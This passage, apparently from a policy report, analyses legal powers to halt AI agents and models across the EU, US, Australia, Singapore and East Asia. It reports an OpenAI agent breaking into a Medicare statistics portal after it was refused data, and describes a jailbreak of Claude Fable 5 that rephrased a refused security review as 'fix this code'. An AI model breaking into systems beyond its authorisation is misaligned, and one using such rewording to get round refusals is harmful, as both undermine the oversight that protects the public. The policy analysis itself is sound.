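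CISA gives all other organisations advice rather than orders. WaterISAC's *CISA Sends Emergency Directive to Mitigate Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice to water utilities, "strongly" urged them to adopt the February measures but noted that only federal civilian agencies had to. Organisations often respond slowly to such appeals. In 2025, they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those under active attack, and the median fix took 43 days, according to Verizon figures that CISA officials cited in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The figures don't compare organisations under orders with those that weren't, so they can't show how much difference an order makes.

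CISA's dealings with AI developers are voluntary as well. In October 2026, CISA and the National Security Agency published nonbinding guidance urging developers to strengthen the isolated environments where they test models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called it the most detailed federal guidance on the subject.

The statute also lets the Secretary use the government's intrusion-prevention tools on agency systems when a threat is imminent and a directive would probably be too slow. The Cyber Policy Portal lists one form of outside review for emergency directives, a report to Congress by 1 February each year on the action taken. That may be enough review when one part of the government gives orders to another, but it would be very little for a private company that had lost its customers for a week because of such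 an order.

### Australia's intervention power

Some countries do let the government give such orders to private companies. Australia's Parliament added Part 3A to the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act in 2021. The Minister for Home Affairs signs an authorisation at the request of the department's Secretary, who then issues the directions. The minister must be satisfied of all of the following:

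- An incident, such as a cyber attack, has happened, is under way or is imminent, and it affects or is likely to affect a critical infrastructure asset.
- There is a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security.
- No other federal, state or territory regulatory system offers a practical and effective response.

The Secretary can then demand information, or direct a company to do or stop doing a specified thing. Before a direction is given, the minister must also find that the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself, and that the direction is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. Refusing to comply is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. A company that complies in good faith is not liable for damages, so a host could cut off a customer's agent without fearing the kind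 of lawsuit DigiCert faced over its certificates.

If a direction would not be practical or effective, Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), may enter the company's systems, alter or delete data and disconnect machines. The Prime Minister and the Defence Minister must both agree to this.

This can happen quickly if the ministers can be reached. The Home Affairs Minister normally has to consult the company before authorising a direction to act, unless the delay would frustrate the measure. In urgent cases the minister can give the authorisation orally and put it in writing within 48 hours. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, though the minister can grant a new one.

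These decisions receive less review. Parliament excluded them from the usual statute for challenging federal decisions in court, although a company can still ask the courts whether the minister acted within the law. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security oversees ASD's part, and the parliamentary intelligence committee receives a report. None of these bodies has to approve an order before it takes effect.

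### Singapore's emergency measures

Section 23 of Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018 is shorter and broader. It too requires a minister to sign a document, in this case a certificate. The minister must be satisfied that the measures are necessary to prevent, detect or counter a serious and imminent threat to an essential service, or to Singapore's national security, defence, foreign relations, economy, public health, public safety or public order.

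The certificate can direct "any person or organisation" to take whatever measures are necessary against a threat to a computer or a class of computers. It can also authorise the organisation it names to demand information from others. In a cross-platform incident, for example, a bank named in the certificate could require a host to explain how an agent was connected to its servers. These duties override contracts, so a host could not use a customer's service agreement to justify waiting. Anyone who fails to comply without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$50,000, up to ten years in prison, or both.

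The section does not require the minister to consult the company or to show that the company has refused to act. It sets no expiry date and provides no right of appeal. A company could ask the High Court for judicial review, but courts tend to defer to ministers on questions of national security.

Singapore also has a less drastic power that doesn't require a certificate. Under section 20, an officer investigating a serious cybersecurity incident can order remedial steps on an affected computer, such as disconnecting it from a network. For a single compromised server in Singapore, this power would probably be faster to use.

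### Which AI companies these powers reach

None of these laws mentions AI agents, so whether they cover a company depends on what else it does. The table shows how the laws likely apply to the three kinds of company in the invoice example.

| Power | Cloud host | AI developer | Retailer using an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 supervisors | Yes, if medium-sized or larger | Unclear; a model service might count as cloud computing | Usually no |
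| CISA emergency directives | Only through federal systems it runs | Only through federal systems it runs | No |
| Australia, Part 3A | Probably, if it handles data for governments or critical infrastructure | Unclear; it might count as a data-processing provider | No, apart from a few large grocery chains |
| Singapore, section 23 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The developer is the hardest to classify. Its model processes customers' data, often on a large scale, which may make the developer a data-processing provider in Australia or a cloud service provider in the EU. But legislators wrote these categories with storage and rented servers in mind, so a developer that received an order could reasonably argue that the law did not cover it. No court appears to have settled the point.

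An Australian or Singaporean minister can realistically compel a foreign company only if it has staff, servers or money in the minister's country. If an American developer has none of these, the minister can still order its local customers and hosts to disconnect from its model, but the agent may keep working elsewhere.

Both countries' emergency powers also have high thresholds. A retailer's agent that pays forged invoices is a serious problem for the retailer and its bank, but does not threaten Australia's economic stability or Singapore's essential services. An attack that shut down several hospitals might well qualify. Many incidents that require two or three companies to act together would be too small for these powers and too urgent for a regulator's ordinary procedures.

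### The Medicare portal case

An agency also has to know about an incident before it can order anything. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

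Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, learned of this almost three months later. Most of the dates below come from government emails and messages that a minister released in November, as described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* is the source for the report to ASD.

| Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern time) | Event |
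|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email during a daily check |
| 14 September | Staff begin to confirm that the weakness is real |
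| 15 September | Services Australia reports the incident to ASD |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of it |

The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept any access. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

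Stronger powers would not have stopped this agent. The government could not have acted in June because it did not know what was happening, and by September there was probably nothing left to cut off. Part 3A would have been a poor fit anyway, because the harm was far below the Act's threshold and the Act generally excludes assets that the federal government owns.

OpenAI held the information for at least 29 days after recording the incident. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It is reasonable for a company to want to get the facts right, but an agency that is supposed to stop an incident needs the first report while the facts are still uncertain.

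Existing reporting duties would not have ensured that authorities learned of the break-in at Services Australia. Australian law gives operators of critical infrastructure 12 hours to report the most serious cyber incidents, and the EU's NIS2 Directive requires an early warning within 24 hours. Both duties fall on the organisation that suffers the incident, but Services Australia had not noticed anything. Neither law requires a company to report an incident just because its agent has broken into someone else's system.

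The government also lost time. Nobody opened the email for about 36 hours, and the officials who coordinate a national response did not hear about it until nine days after it arrived. In a live attack, that delay would have mattered more than any question of legal authority.

In *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had made a similar disclosure about US federal sites. With prompt notice, CISA could have directed the agencies that run those sites to close the affected pages, but it could not have directed OpenAI to stop the agents.

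### Whether a CERT should decide

One answer is to let CERTs issue quarantine orders themselves. A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give CISA a role in such decisions. The practical case for giving CERTs this power is strong, because they are better prepared than a minister's office to respond in the middle of the night. NIS2 requires CSIRTs to have staff available at all times, several ways of being contacted and a backup workspace. Their staff can read an attack log, and they often know the security staff at the companies they would need to call.

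Speed matters more as attackers automate. Attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, according to research by the security company Elastic cited in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. In the alert covered by the article, CISA advised organisations to decide in advance which staff may contain an attack. Governments could do the same, but they would have to pay for it, and AFCEA describes severe cuts to the budgets and staff of US civilian agencies.

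The main objection to letting CERTs order shutdowns is that companies may stop reporting incidents to them. A company that reports an incident to a CERT today gets help. If the CERT could also shut down the company's service, the company's lawyers might advise it not to report until it was certain. NIS2 seems to address a similar concern. Recital 41, reproduced in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, suggests separating a CSIRT's operational work from supervision when both belong to one authority, to strengthen companies' trust in the team. Under Article 30, a voluntary report must not create obligations the company would not otherwise have had. Australia passed a law in 2024 that limits how ASD may use what companies tell it about an incident.

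These protections show that legislators took the risk seriously, but they don't show how large it is. There is also evidence that goodwill alone does not get companies to report promptly. In 2021 Rachel Noble, then head of ASD, told a parliamentary committee that one company was still slow to share data almost two weeks into an attack, and that attackers hit it again three months later. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about an intrusion, even though no Australian CERT had the power to shut down its models.

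It would probably be better for the CERT to collect the evidence and contact the companies, and for an official outside the team to sign the order. Australia already divides the work roughly this way. ASD has the technicians, and the Home Affairs Minister authorises the directions. The extra step takes time, and the official would need to be as easy to reach at night as the CERT. Companies would also need to know that a voluntary report could lead to an order, because the CERT could hardly conceal an attack in progress from the official who could stop it.

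## What market regulators can order

Product regulators can already issue orders that most CERTs cannot. If a toaster catches fire, a national authority can order the manufacturer to stop selling that model and recall those already sold, normally without approval from a minister or court. The EU's AI Act extends this approach to AI. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on the EU market and can have them restricted, withdrawn or recalled, enforce most of the Act's rules for AI systems. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many systems.

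An agent usually falls under both sets of rules because it combines a program with a general-purpose model. A responder in the EU might therefore ask a national authority to act against the agent and ask the Commission to act against the model.

### From a suspected risk to a recall

Article 79 of the Act sets out the procedure for AI systems, which begins when a national authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, the risk must be to health, safety or fundamental rights. The rest of the definition comes from Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. The retailer whose agent pays forged invoices has lost money, which is not a health or safety issue, though an authority might try to invoke the right to property.

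The authority then evaluates whether the system complies with the Act, paying particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups, according to the European Commission's official summary, *Article 79*. If it finds a breach, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system. "Operator" covers the provider (the company that puts the system on the market), the deployer, importers and distributors. The authority can make its finding "in the course of that evaluation", according to the wording on ai-act-law.eu, so it need not complete the evaluation first.

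| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the system | National authority | No fixed limit |
| Correct, withdraw or recall it | Operator | Whatever the authority sets, up to 15 working days |
| Prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall it if the operator has not done enough | National authority | No fixed limit, but only after the operator's time has run out |
| Object to the national measure | Other member states or the Commission | Three months, or 30 days for a prohibited practice |
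| Decide whether a disputed measure is justified | Commission | Six months from the notice, or 60 days for a prohibited practice |

The authority can give the operator at most 15 working days, though other product laws may set a shorter limit, and it could give only an hour. Measures the authority takes itself are provisional and apply only in its own country. It must notify the Commission and the other member states of them without undue delay.

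A provisional measure stays in force during the later review. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must restrict the system too. If somebody objects, the agent could in principle keep working in those countries for six months while the Commission decides. To prevent this, the Act requires the operator to correct every copy it has made available in the EU, but an operator that has just ignored one authority may be slow to comply.

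An authority can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act. High-risk systems are those used for purposes the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or credit scoring, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Under Article 82, if a compliant high-risk system endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the authority must require the operator to remove the risk. The authority must still evaluate the system and consult the national body that protects fundamental rights. Article 82 has no 15-day maximum, so the authority sets the deadline.

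Two other articles deal with companies that have not met formal requirements. Article 80 lets an authority re-examine a system whose provider has declared that it is not high-risk. Article 83 covers missing paperwork, such as technical documentation or the CE mark that shows a product meets EU rules. If the provider doesn't fix this, the authority can restrict or recall the system without proving that it has harmed anyone. In an incident, it might be much easier to prove that a document is missing than to prove what caused an agent's behaviour.

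### Recall by remote control

Withdrawal is of little use against an agent that is already running, because it only stops further supply. Recall is more useful because Article 3(16) defines it as any measure aimed at returning a system to its provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. According to Perez, this definition extends the authorities' market powers to systems in operation.

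Recalling an AI agent may be much faster than recalling a physical product. A toaster recall takes months because thousands of people have to read a notice and return the toaster. If an agent runs on its provider's own servers, the provider can disable it for every customer by refusing their requests. The authority could also require less than a full recall. It may order any appropriate corrective action, which could include disconnecting a few named agents if the provider can tell them apart from the rest.

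The definition covers only systems that someone has made available to deployers. OpenAI had not released the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before release. An authority could argue that the agents were no longer part of a test once they were on the open internet, but OpenAI would have a strong reply based on the Act's text.

These orders bind only operators, which is a bigger problem in a cross-platform incident. In the invoice example, the retailer (a deployer) and the agent's maker (a provider) are both operators, so an authority could order either to act. The cloud host that only rents out the server and the bank that receives the payments are not operators.

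### Acting before the hearing

Under Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the authority must normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond before issuing an order. The company then has another 15 working days to comply, so an agent could keep running for five weeks after the authority decided to act.

The same article lets the authority issue the order immediately, without a prior hearing, if health, safety or another public interest protected by law makes the matter too urgent to wait. The authority must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order. The order must state its exact grounds and tell the company how to challenge it. National courts hear these challenges and decide under their own rules whether to grant a stay, which suspends the order in the meantime.

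Regulation 2019/1020 also has a stronger rule for products that present a *serious* risk, meaning one that requires rapid intervention. Authorities must have these products withdrawn or recalled if nothing else will remove the risk, or prohibit their sale. They don't have to give the operator a chance to fix the problem first. But more specific provisions in other EU laws take precedence over the regulation, so a provider could argue that Article 79 of the AI Act, which gives the operator a period to respond, applies instead. No court appears to have decided the point.

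The regulation also lets authorities give orders to companies other than the operator. If there is no other effective way to eliminate a serious risk, an authority can require the removal of content about the product from a website or app. If that fails, it can require internet service companies to restrict access to the site or app. The drafters had online shops in mind. Such an order could cut customers off from the web page through which they use a dangerous agent, but it would not stop an agent that works in the background through a direct connection to its tools.

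### What providers and deployers must do themselves

The AI Act also requires companies to stop their own systems in some situations without waiting for an order. These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and each depends on a different person noticing a different problem.

Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state, so it leaves open what to do with an agent stopped halfway through a task.

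Under Article 20, a provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system if it has reason to consider that the system breaks the Act's rules. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. This duty depends on a breach of the rules, so a provider that believes its paperwork and testing were in order may conclude that the duty doesn't apply to a harmful agent.

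Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend its use of a system if it has reason to consider that using the system in accordance with the instructions may endanger people. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority. Perez objects that the provider writes those instructions and that the deployer gets no independent means of finding the risks. Because the duty refers to use in accordance with the instructions, it could also be read as not applying when a criminal has hijacked a hospital's agent, since the danger then comes from misuse. Most hospitals would probably disconnect the agent anyway.

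These duties require companies to notify one another in sequence. A provider must report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days in certain cases, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Perez points out that the Act sets the order in which companies notify each other but not the order in which they act, and that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

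The duties can also pass to a company that is poorly equipped to carry them out. If a retailer puts its own name on another company's high-risk system or substantially modifies it, the retailer becomes its provider under Article 25. The original developer must cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but Perez notes that the Act requires this help mainly for compliance checks. During an incident, the retailer could have to disable a system that runs on the developer's servers.

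### The Commission's powers over a model

For general-purpose models, the Commission acts through its AI Office. It can ask the developer for documents. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if these aren't enough, or to investigate "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A scientific panel can alert it to such a risk. To carry out an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

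Article 93 then lets the Commission request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a developer that fails to comply with such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On a favourable reading, the article means the Commission could ask a developer to restrict a model on the day it learns of a disaster. Only a request to reduce a systemic risk expressly depends on an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A request to restrict or recall the model has to be "necessary and appropriate", and the preliminary talks with the developer, which the Act calls a structured dialogue, are optional. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in Regulation 2019/1020, but those rights are subject to an exception for urgent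 cases.

However, no provision lets the Commission order an interim measure against a model. Other EU laws do allow interim measures. Under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, the Commission can order them against the largest platforms if it has made a preliminary finding of a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users. Data protection authorities can adopt urgent provisional measures for up to three months. Under the AI Act, the Commission has to rely on the exception to a hearing, and a developer could argue that the "necessary and appropriate" standard requires better evidence than anyone has in the first hour of an incident.

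The Commission also cannot switch the model off itself if the developer refuses. It can fine the developer, but it must first send its preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to respond. The threat of a fine may be enough to persuade a company that has an office in Brussels and could lose European customers. It would have little effect on an anonymous group that has released an open-weight model. Perez also found no binding stop provision addressed to the online libraries that distribute such models.

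A developer may already have promised to act without a regulator's order. Developers that sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if they determine that its systemic risks are not acceptable. Under the code, those risks include humans losing the ability to shut down a model. But Perez stresses that each developer judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

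The larger difficulty for a quarantine is that withdrawing a popular model to stop one retailer's agent would also cut off the model's other users. The Commission could ask the developer for a narrower restriction, such as refusing requests from one account. The general wording of Article 93 seems to allow this, although its drafters appear to have been thinking of whole models.

### What applies in December 2026

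Many of the powers described so far exist in law but have little to apply to yet, because the EU has postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed them, cites the late arrival of technical standards and of national authorities. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators separated it from a larger package and rushed it through to beat the August deadline.

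| Provisions | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Articles 79 to 83, powers over AI systems | Apply since 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14, 20 and 26 for sensitive uses such as hiring | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for AI safety components in regulated products | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Article 5, prohibited practices | Applies since February 2025, with new bans on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
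| Article 50, duties to tell people about AI | Applies since 2 August 2026, with extra time until 2 December for some older systems |
| Articles 92, 93 and 101, powers over models | Apply since 2 August 2026 |

In December 2026, a national authority has its powers but can't use them to enforce most of the rules that would matter in an incident. According to the Act's introductory text, in an unofficial copy on Springlex, the Article 79 procedure is meant for high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that break the transparency rules. The Omnibus postponed both the duties for high-risk systems and the rules for classifying them, which leaves only the other two groups. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply may be exempt for longer, because the rules generally won't cover them until their design changes significantly.

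The authority probably could not act against the retailer's agent at all. Paying invoices is not on the list of sensitive uses, so the agent would not be high-risk even in 2028. The authority would have better grounds against an agent that tricked people into sending money while pretending to be human. That could break the transparency rules and perhaps the ban on harmful manipulation.

The Commission can already use its Article 93 powers over models that came on the market in or after August 2025. The few older models have until August 2027 to comply. For a serious incident in December 2026 that involves a commercial model, Article 93 is probably the most useful power in the AI Act.

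### Who supervises a developer's own agents

The Omnibus also changed who supervises agents that run on their provider's own model. If the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system, the AI Office alone supervises the provider. It also supervises AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems built on a provider's own model, including those for critical infrastructure, courts and certain financial institutions.

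If a retailer uses an agent that OpenAI built on OpenAI's own model, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and the national authority supervises the retailer. If the retailer builds its own agent on the same model, the national authority supervises the agent and the Commission supervises the model. In either case, both the EU and national regulators would have to sign an emergency order covering both companies.

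The advantage of concentrating these powers in the AI Office is that, in the first case, a single office can deal with the developer about both the model and the agent. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union gave it the powers of a national authority, including the corrective measures in Article 16(3) of Regulation 2019/1020, one of which is to render a product inoperable. It can also order the developer to keep data and explain how the system works. A developer that ignores an order for corrective action can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The AI Act provides no daily penalty when a developer ignores a request about a model.

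The AI Office normally has to send a company its preliminary findings before it declares a breach. The Omnibus's introductory text suggests that the office can use the Article 16(3) measures separately, because the new procedure does not restrict them. This would make it easier to issue an urgent order, although a company might well contest that reading. The Court of Justice of the European Union reviews the office's decisions, and challenging a decision does not automatically suspend it.

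National authorities have a weaker position in this arrangement. An authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request for action. The AI Office must respond without undue delay, but it has up to four months to tell the authority whether it intends to act. Before the AI Office restricts or recalls a system, it must notify the national authority for each affected market, which could mean up to 27 notifications.

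### The crisis mechanism for large platforms

Article 36 of the Digital Services Act is the only EU power explicitly designed to address several platforms at once. It applies when extraordinary circumstances cause a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The Commission can then adopt a decision requiring one or more of the largest online platforms or search engines to assess whether their services contribute to the threat, take measures against it, and report back. The largest platforms and search engines are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has formally designated.

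This power appears close to a cross-platform order, because a single Commission decision could cover a social network, an app store and a marketplace. If thousands of agents were spreading false evacuation orders during a flood, the Commission could require all of the affected platforms to respond. It can fine a company that fails to comply up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The Commission's power would work badly as a quarantine order, though. The Commission can act only on a recommendation from a board of national regulators, which has to meet and agree first. More importantly, the platforms choose the measures. The Commission can require them to do something effective about the agents but cannot tell them all to block a particular account at 3 p.m. If the measures don't work, it can later ask a platform to reconsider. The required action can last up to three months, with one possible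 extension of the same length, which is a sensible period for dealing with disinformation in a pandemic or a war.

It also does not cover the right companies. An ordinary cloud host is not an online platform under the Digital Services Act, because it stores customers' data without spreading it to the public. A chatbot is covered only if the Commission has designated it or a service it is part of. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold for designation, but designating that feature would not clearly cover agents that businesses build on OpenAI's models.

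### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea has the most direct power. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask the developers, providers or users of an intelligent system to activate an "emergency shutdown" when this is needed to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Recipients must comply unless they have good cause not to. The official doesn't have to complete an evaluation, find a breach or wait for the company to fail.

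Perez doubts that this could work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across all of central government with no dedicated organisation behind it. Two ministries could call two different companies, or each could assume that the other had called. One advantage of spreading the power is that the health ministry could act on an agent in a hospital without first persuading a technology regulator. A more basic problem is that the law only lets the science minister recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown, so a company may not have one when an official asks it to use it.

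Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does little about this. It lets the science minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation. It also provides for funding research into how to carry out the older law's emergency shutdown, which suggests the government does not consider the problem solved.

When a serious incident occurs, Article 12 of Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system promptly and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must report the incident and help with the response. The competent state agency can require a temporary suspension or recall "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibilities among the national laws he studied.

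The Vietnamese law gives the authority a further power over systems that were already running when the law took effect. Their operators have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. If the authority determines during that time that a system poses a risk of serious harm, it can request that the system stop, even if nothing has happened yet. Most of the systems covered will still be in that period in December 2026.

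China's rules are mainly meant to control information. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, providers must stop generating and transmitting illegal content when they discover it, and regulators can suspend a service. Perez describes suspension as the last step, after warnings and an order to make corrections. But the translated text also allows it when "the circumstances are serious", so a regulator could probably suspend a service quickly. For services from abroad, the national internet regulator can ask other Chinese bodies to take technical measures. AI rules rarely direct one authority to enlist others in this way.

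New Chinese rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. App stores must refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Several regulators can order a provider to stop a service, but the fines of 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (roughly €1,300 to €26,000) are small for a large company. These measures do not fit an agent emptying a bank account without producing illegal content.

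### How rare these powers are

The forty instruments in Perez's survey include international principles, technical standards and company policies as well as laws. The seven with binding provisions each contain a public power to order a halt, a private duty to stop, or a requirement to build in the ability to stop:

- the EU's AI Act
- California's AI Transparency Act
- China's measures on generative AI and on human-like AI services
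- Korea's two framework acts
- Vietnam's AI law

The count is generous enough to include California, whose law requires a provider to cancel a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The system keeps running for every other customer.

Of the seven laws, only the AI Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law deal with an AI system in operation. The rest concern a service or its use. Perez reads the AI Act as leaving private companies to stop a running system, and treats the public powers as applying to the market. This reading seems a little strict, because he also acknowledges that a recall can include disabling a system in use. A national authority that ordered such a recall would stop the agent, even if the power is classed as a market power.

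The other 33 instruments either don't mention stopping or have no legal force to require it. For instance, the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI include commitments about delaying development or release, but none about halting a model that is already running. Perez also found that no instrument in force covers three of his six control points: the servers a deployment runs on, the processors and the power supply.

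Perez's survey of forty instruments may understate the legal powers available to a responder. It leaves out laws that regulate existing activities in which companies now use AI, such as NIS2, the Digital Services Act and Singapore's Cybersecurity Act. His finding that AI law offers little in an emergency is convincing, but governments can use other laws.

### Can a product regulator act in minutes?

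Market regulators can arguably act fast enough to stop an agent during an incident. The 15 working days are a maximum, and regulators can skip the hearing in urgent cases. They also know how to use such powers without a judge. A provider can disable a hosted agent as soon as it receives the order, so a dangerous agent that runs on one company's servers may be easier to recall than a faulty car.

Italy's data protection authority has shown that a regulator can act quickly against an AI service. On 30 March 2023, its president signed an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there the next day and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The order rested on data protection law, but it resembled an urgent product measure. The president could sign it alone and leave his colleagues to confirm it.

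The Italian authority got its result in a day but had taken much longer to decide. Its order cited a data leak at OpenAI from ten days earlier. An authority under the AI Act would also need time to decide, because it has to establish that a system presents a risk and, in most cases, that it breaks a rule. In the first minutes of an incident, nobody may know which company's system is involved or whether its technical documentation is complete. NIS2 requires incident response teams to keep staff on call at night, but the AI Act has no such requirement for market surveillance authorities.

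With preparation, an authority could probably get an order to a single known provider within hours when people's health or safety was at stake. It would need an official on duty, a draft order ready, and a contact at the provider who could carry it out. Preparation by one regulator would not be enough for a coordinated order to a developer, a deployer and a host, because the host is outside the AI Act and the other two may have different supervisors.

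Market regulators may be more useful after someone else has stopped the agent. A company that suspends its agent may want to restart it two days later, before anyone understands what went wrong. Under Regulation 2019/1020, an authority can set conditions that a product must meet before it returns to the market. A cybersecurity agency or a court might stop the agent for a day, and the product regulator could then keep it off the national market until the provider fixed the fault.

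## What the US executive can order under existing law

The United States has no AI product regulator with powers like those of EU regulators, and CISA's emergency directives bind only federal agencies. When US officials wanted two AI models taken offline in June 2026, they used export controls, which Congress designed mainly to keep goods and technical knowledge from foreign adversaries. Anthropic withdrew both models within hours, but had to do so for every customer worldwide.

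### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked dangerous. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

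Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, then found a jailbreak for Fable, meaning a way around its safeguards. Anthropic says their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the researchers' report at Anthropic's invitation. By her description, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security issues, so they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the fixes.

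Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe.

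The 90-minute deadline was part of a demand made by phone, and nobody has reported a legal order behind it. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), almost three hours after the deadline had passed. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

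The requirement took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m. Lutnick seems to have wanted this. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that evening that the company could no longer offer the model. "That's the point," Lutnick replied, according to people familiar with the call.

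On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide the next day.

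By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, according to the company, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to its most capable future models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing capacity for official tests.

### What each side said

Anthropic and the government gave different accounts of almost everything that led up to the letter. Anthropic's account comes from its own statements and from sources who spoke to Axios. The government's comes from unnamed officials, former White House AI czar David Sacks, and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks, and S&P Global (2026) reported Kessler's testimony to a House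 committee in July.

| Question | Anthropic's account | Officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Did each side have a warning? | It told the government several times about the planned release, and nobody objected | They asked the company to fix or withdraw Fable before sending the letter, and it refused |
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It was narrow, and other public models could find the same flaws | It enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" |
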